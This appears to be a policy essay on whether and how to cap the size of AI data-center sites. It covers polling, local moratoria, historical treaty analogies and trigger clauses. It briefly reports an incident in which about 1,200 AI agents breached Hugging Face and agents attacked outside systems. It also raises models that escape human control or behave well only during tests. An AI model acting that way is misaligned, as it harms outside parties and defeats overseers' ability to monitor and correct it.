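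Most of this worry predates news of the breach, so an early cap would not face an indifferent public. Support for strict rules is less certain. In June the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. Voters could see a facility cap as either a safeguard or a ban, depending on its level and who described it.

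### Is size what does the harm?

A disaster builds support for a facility cap only if people connect it with the size of a site. That connection is difficult to make for the Hugging Face breach, because the agents involved would not have needed a very large site. METR, a research group that investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents. Eight H100s per agent is a generous estimate, since one copy of a large model can serve many agents at once. At that rate they would need 9,600 chips, which is less than 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 and would fit even under the ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path*.

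Defenders of a cap can reply that size matters earlier, when developers train the model. That argument takes several steps: a large site makes a large training run faster, a larger run tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model does more damage if it misbehaves. Each step is plausible, but a company could still say that better training would have prevented the incident on the same hardware. When the *Titanic* sank, it was the largest ship afloat, and governments responded by requiring more lifeboats rather than limiting the size of ships.

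Neighbours of a campus don't need such an explanation, because they can hear the cooling fans and see the cooling towers and new power lines. Noise and local water use rise with the size of the site. Electricity prices are slightly less closely tied to site size, because ten sites of 100 MW use as much power as one of a gigawatt. But a single huge connection can force a utility to build lines and substations that other customers may end up paying for.

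These complaints have produced rules about size. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first statewide pause on large data centers, according to CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. The order stops environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more for up to a year while state officials write standards. Hochul talked about utility bills, water and noise. Fear of rogue agents can't have been the reason, because Hugging Face made its breach public two days after she signed the order.

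New York's data center permitting pause has a threshold in megawatts, which makes it the closest any American state has come to adopting a facility cap. It is narrower than the headlines suggested, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine stress in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) that it is not a blanket moratorium. State legislators want to go further. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* describes a bill that would impose a one-year pause on sites over 20 MW. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill was on its way to the governor by early December.

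New York had little to lose from a moratorium because the largest data centers had not been going there (The News Minute, *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow*), though the order probably affects a 500 MW project in Genesee County (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York acted, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked one hoped-for data center in a town that was struggling after its mill had closed.

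Events in New Mexico suggest that a giant campus can also produce the opposite reaction. Four Democratic legislators proposed a pause there in July, and colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By September the Democratic candidate for governor, Deb Haaland, had added a pause to her platform. She won, and has promised to sign a pause on new large projects on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

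The pause was largely a response to Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI near the Mexican border. It is almost certainly the 1,750 MW site that Epoch AI lists as Stargate New Mexico. Nathan Small, a legislator who backed the project early on, now supports the pause after hearing from constituents about electricity prices and water. So a conspicuous campus can increase support for a limit as well as opposition to one. But the pause covers new projects, not Project Jupiter, which is the one people were angry about.

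Towns and counties have moved faster than states. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had acted to pause construction. In November Mooresville, North Carolina, approved a 12-month pause, and WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026) reports that 56 other municipalities in the state already had one. Moreno Valley, California, began with a 45-day pause while it considered a permanent ban. Cheylynda Barnard, the councilwoman who proposed it, argued that the city had to act before a developer turned up, according to KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026). This is an argument for an early cap, and it worked partly because residents had seen what was happening elsewhere.

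### Do local bans build support for an international one?

Oregon passed the first state ban on spray cans containing CFCs in 1975, and the national ban that followed helped turn DuPont toward an international rule. If enough states restricted large AI campuses, the owners might prefer one federal rule to dozens of local ones. A federal rule might then turn them toward an international one, as the CFC ban helped to do with DuPont.

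The comparison with ozone fails on an important point, because a spray can in Oregon damaged the ozone layer over Australia, while a noisy data center in North Carolina doesn't affect anyone in China. A country can deal with electricity bills, water use and noise without other countries' consent, and without limiting the size of campuses. New Mexico's guardrails bill, for example, would require data centers to cover their own energy costs. An owner who did that, recycled the water and built in the desert would meet most of the complaints with a campus of any size.

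Many local opponents of data centers might dislike a facility cap, because they want fewer data centers near them and a cap on each site would lead to more of them. Under a 100 MW limit, Colossus 2 would become 13 sites, each with its own neighbours. About 6 in 10 Americans support limiting the number of new data centers, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents to a Gallup poll in March opposed building them in their own communities. A cap on a country's total computing power, or a standstill on all new sites, would suit these voters much better.

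Local bans also push projects elsewhere, as industry groups warned in New York. If American projects moved to the UAE or another willing host, more governments would have campuses to defend against a cap.

The moratoria do provide practice. Officials in New York now have to decide how to measure a site's power and what counts as an expansion, and the drafters of a treaty would face the same questions. Politicians have also learned that they can oppose a very large project and win an election. Both help anyone who wants a facility cap, although the people responsible mostly have other aims.

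### Harm that comes too late, and rules that miss

Waiting for harm makes sense only if the first harm is survivable. Many advocates of a cap fear an AI system that permanently escapes human control, after which nobody could negotiate a cap. Collingridge's advice to learn from mistakes assumes that small mistakes will come early enough to serve as warnings. The events of 2026 give that assumption some support. The Hugging Face breach was alarming but did little damage, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry.

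Warnings may become less clear over time. OpenAI writes that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. A company that trains its agents until they stop misbehaving in tests may have fixed the behaviour, or only taught them to behave during tests. If more capable models show fewer signs of trouble, the most useful warnings could come early, when the public is least willing to accept a limit.

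Rules written after a shock also tend to address the visible harm and miss the larger one. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was a response to public fear of fallout, and it moved nuclear tests underground. Fallout declined, but the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and the arms race continued. Similarly, a facility cap signed after a protest about water could spread computing across many smaller sites without reducing the total.

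A cap adopted after visible harm could also be too broad. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that a political backlash could lead to poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers. It recommends preparing now, despite uncertainty about how large the risks are. That advice also suits supporters of a facility cap, because negotiators in a hurry use the drafts they already have, as the Chernobyl conventions show.

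### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

Governments that won't accept a cap today might agree to one that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. That would let them do the slow work of drafting before a disaster, instead of spending months on it afterward while sites keep growing.

States have written such clauses before. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if any signatory of the 1922 treaty failed to accept it by April 1937. Japan refused, the limit rose, and the United States, which had designed its new battleships to take either size, fitted the larger guns. The clause worked as intended, but it released countries from a limit, which is much easier than imposing one when it would burden them most.

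Since 2017 the commission that manages Atlantic tuna has used a trigger for northern albacore, a formula that reduces the catch if the stock falls below an agreed level. The parties all accept the method for estimating the stock, and the catch changes a little at a time. A trigger for AI has neither advantage. A clause requiring deaths or heavy financial losses would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, while one covering any attack by an AI agent on an outside system would have applied several times in 2026, to more than one company.

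Capability thresholds avoid this difficulty because they could take effect before anyone was harmed. Amodei and OpenAI both propose such thresholds, though for training and release rather than for facilities. The thresholds depend on companies' own measurements, and OpenAI concedes that interpreting its standards would take some judgment. A government that expected to lose from the cap would interpret them in its own favor.

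A trigger would also give governments another reason to hide accidents if reporting one would freeze their own campuses. The Soviet Union said nothing in public about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the fallout two days later, even though it faced no such trigger. Evaluators with permanent access to the companies, as Amodei proposes, would help if they could report to other governments as well as their own.

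A dormant clause wouldn't do much to slow construction either. The $40 billion campus that would earn $60 billion over five years would make its owner $20 billion if it stayed open, and lose the owner $40 billion if a trigger closed it on opening day without compensation. The owner would therefore build unless it thought the chance of closure was above one in three. If the closure came three years later, the campus would already have earned $36 billion, and the owner would build even if it thought the chance was 80 percent. Owners will mostly build as though the clause didn't exist, so by the time the cap applies, it will require a rollback.

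A trigger that imposed a standstill would avoid that. Existing campuses would keep their surplus, the parties would not have to predict the right level years ahead, and inspectors would need only a record of each site's size on the day the standstill began. Half-built campuses would still cause disputes, so the clause would have to cover them in advance, as the Montreal Protocol did for factories.

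Such a clause might be easier to sign because neither side knows when the trigger would apply, and so neither knows exactly what gap it would freeze. Beijing could hope that campuses like DeepSeek's would have opened by then, and Washington could expect to be further ahead. But both governments can already guess from Epoch AI's chip forecasts that a freeze before 2030 would favor the United States.
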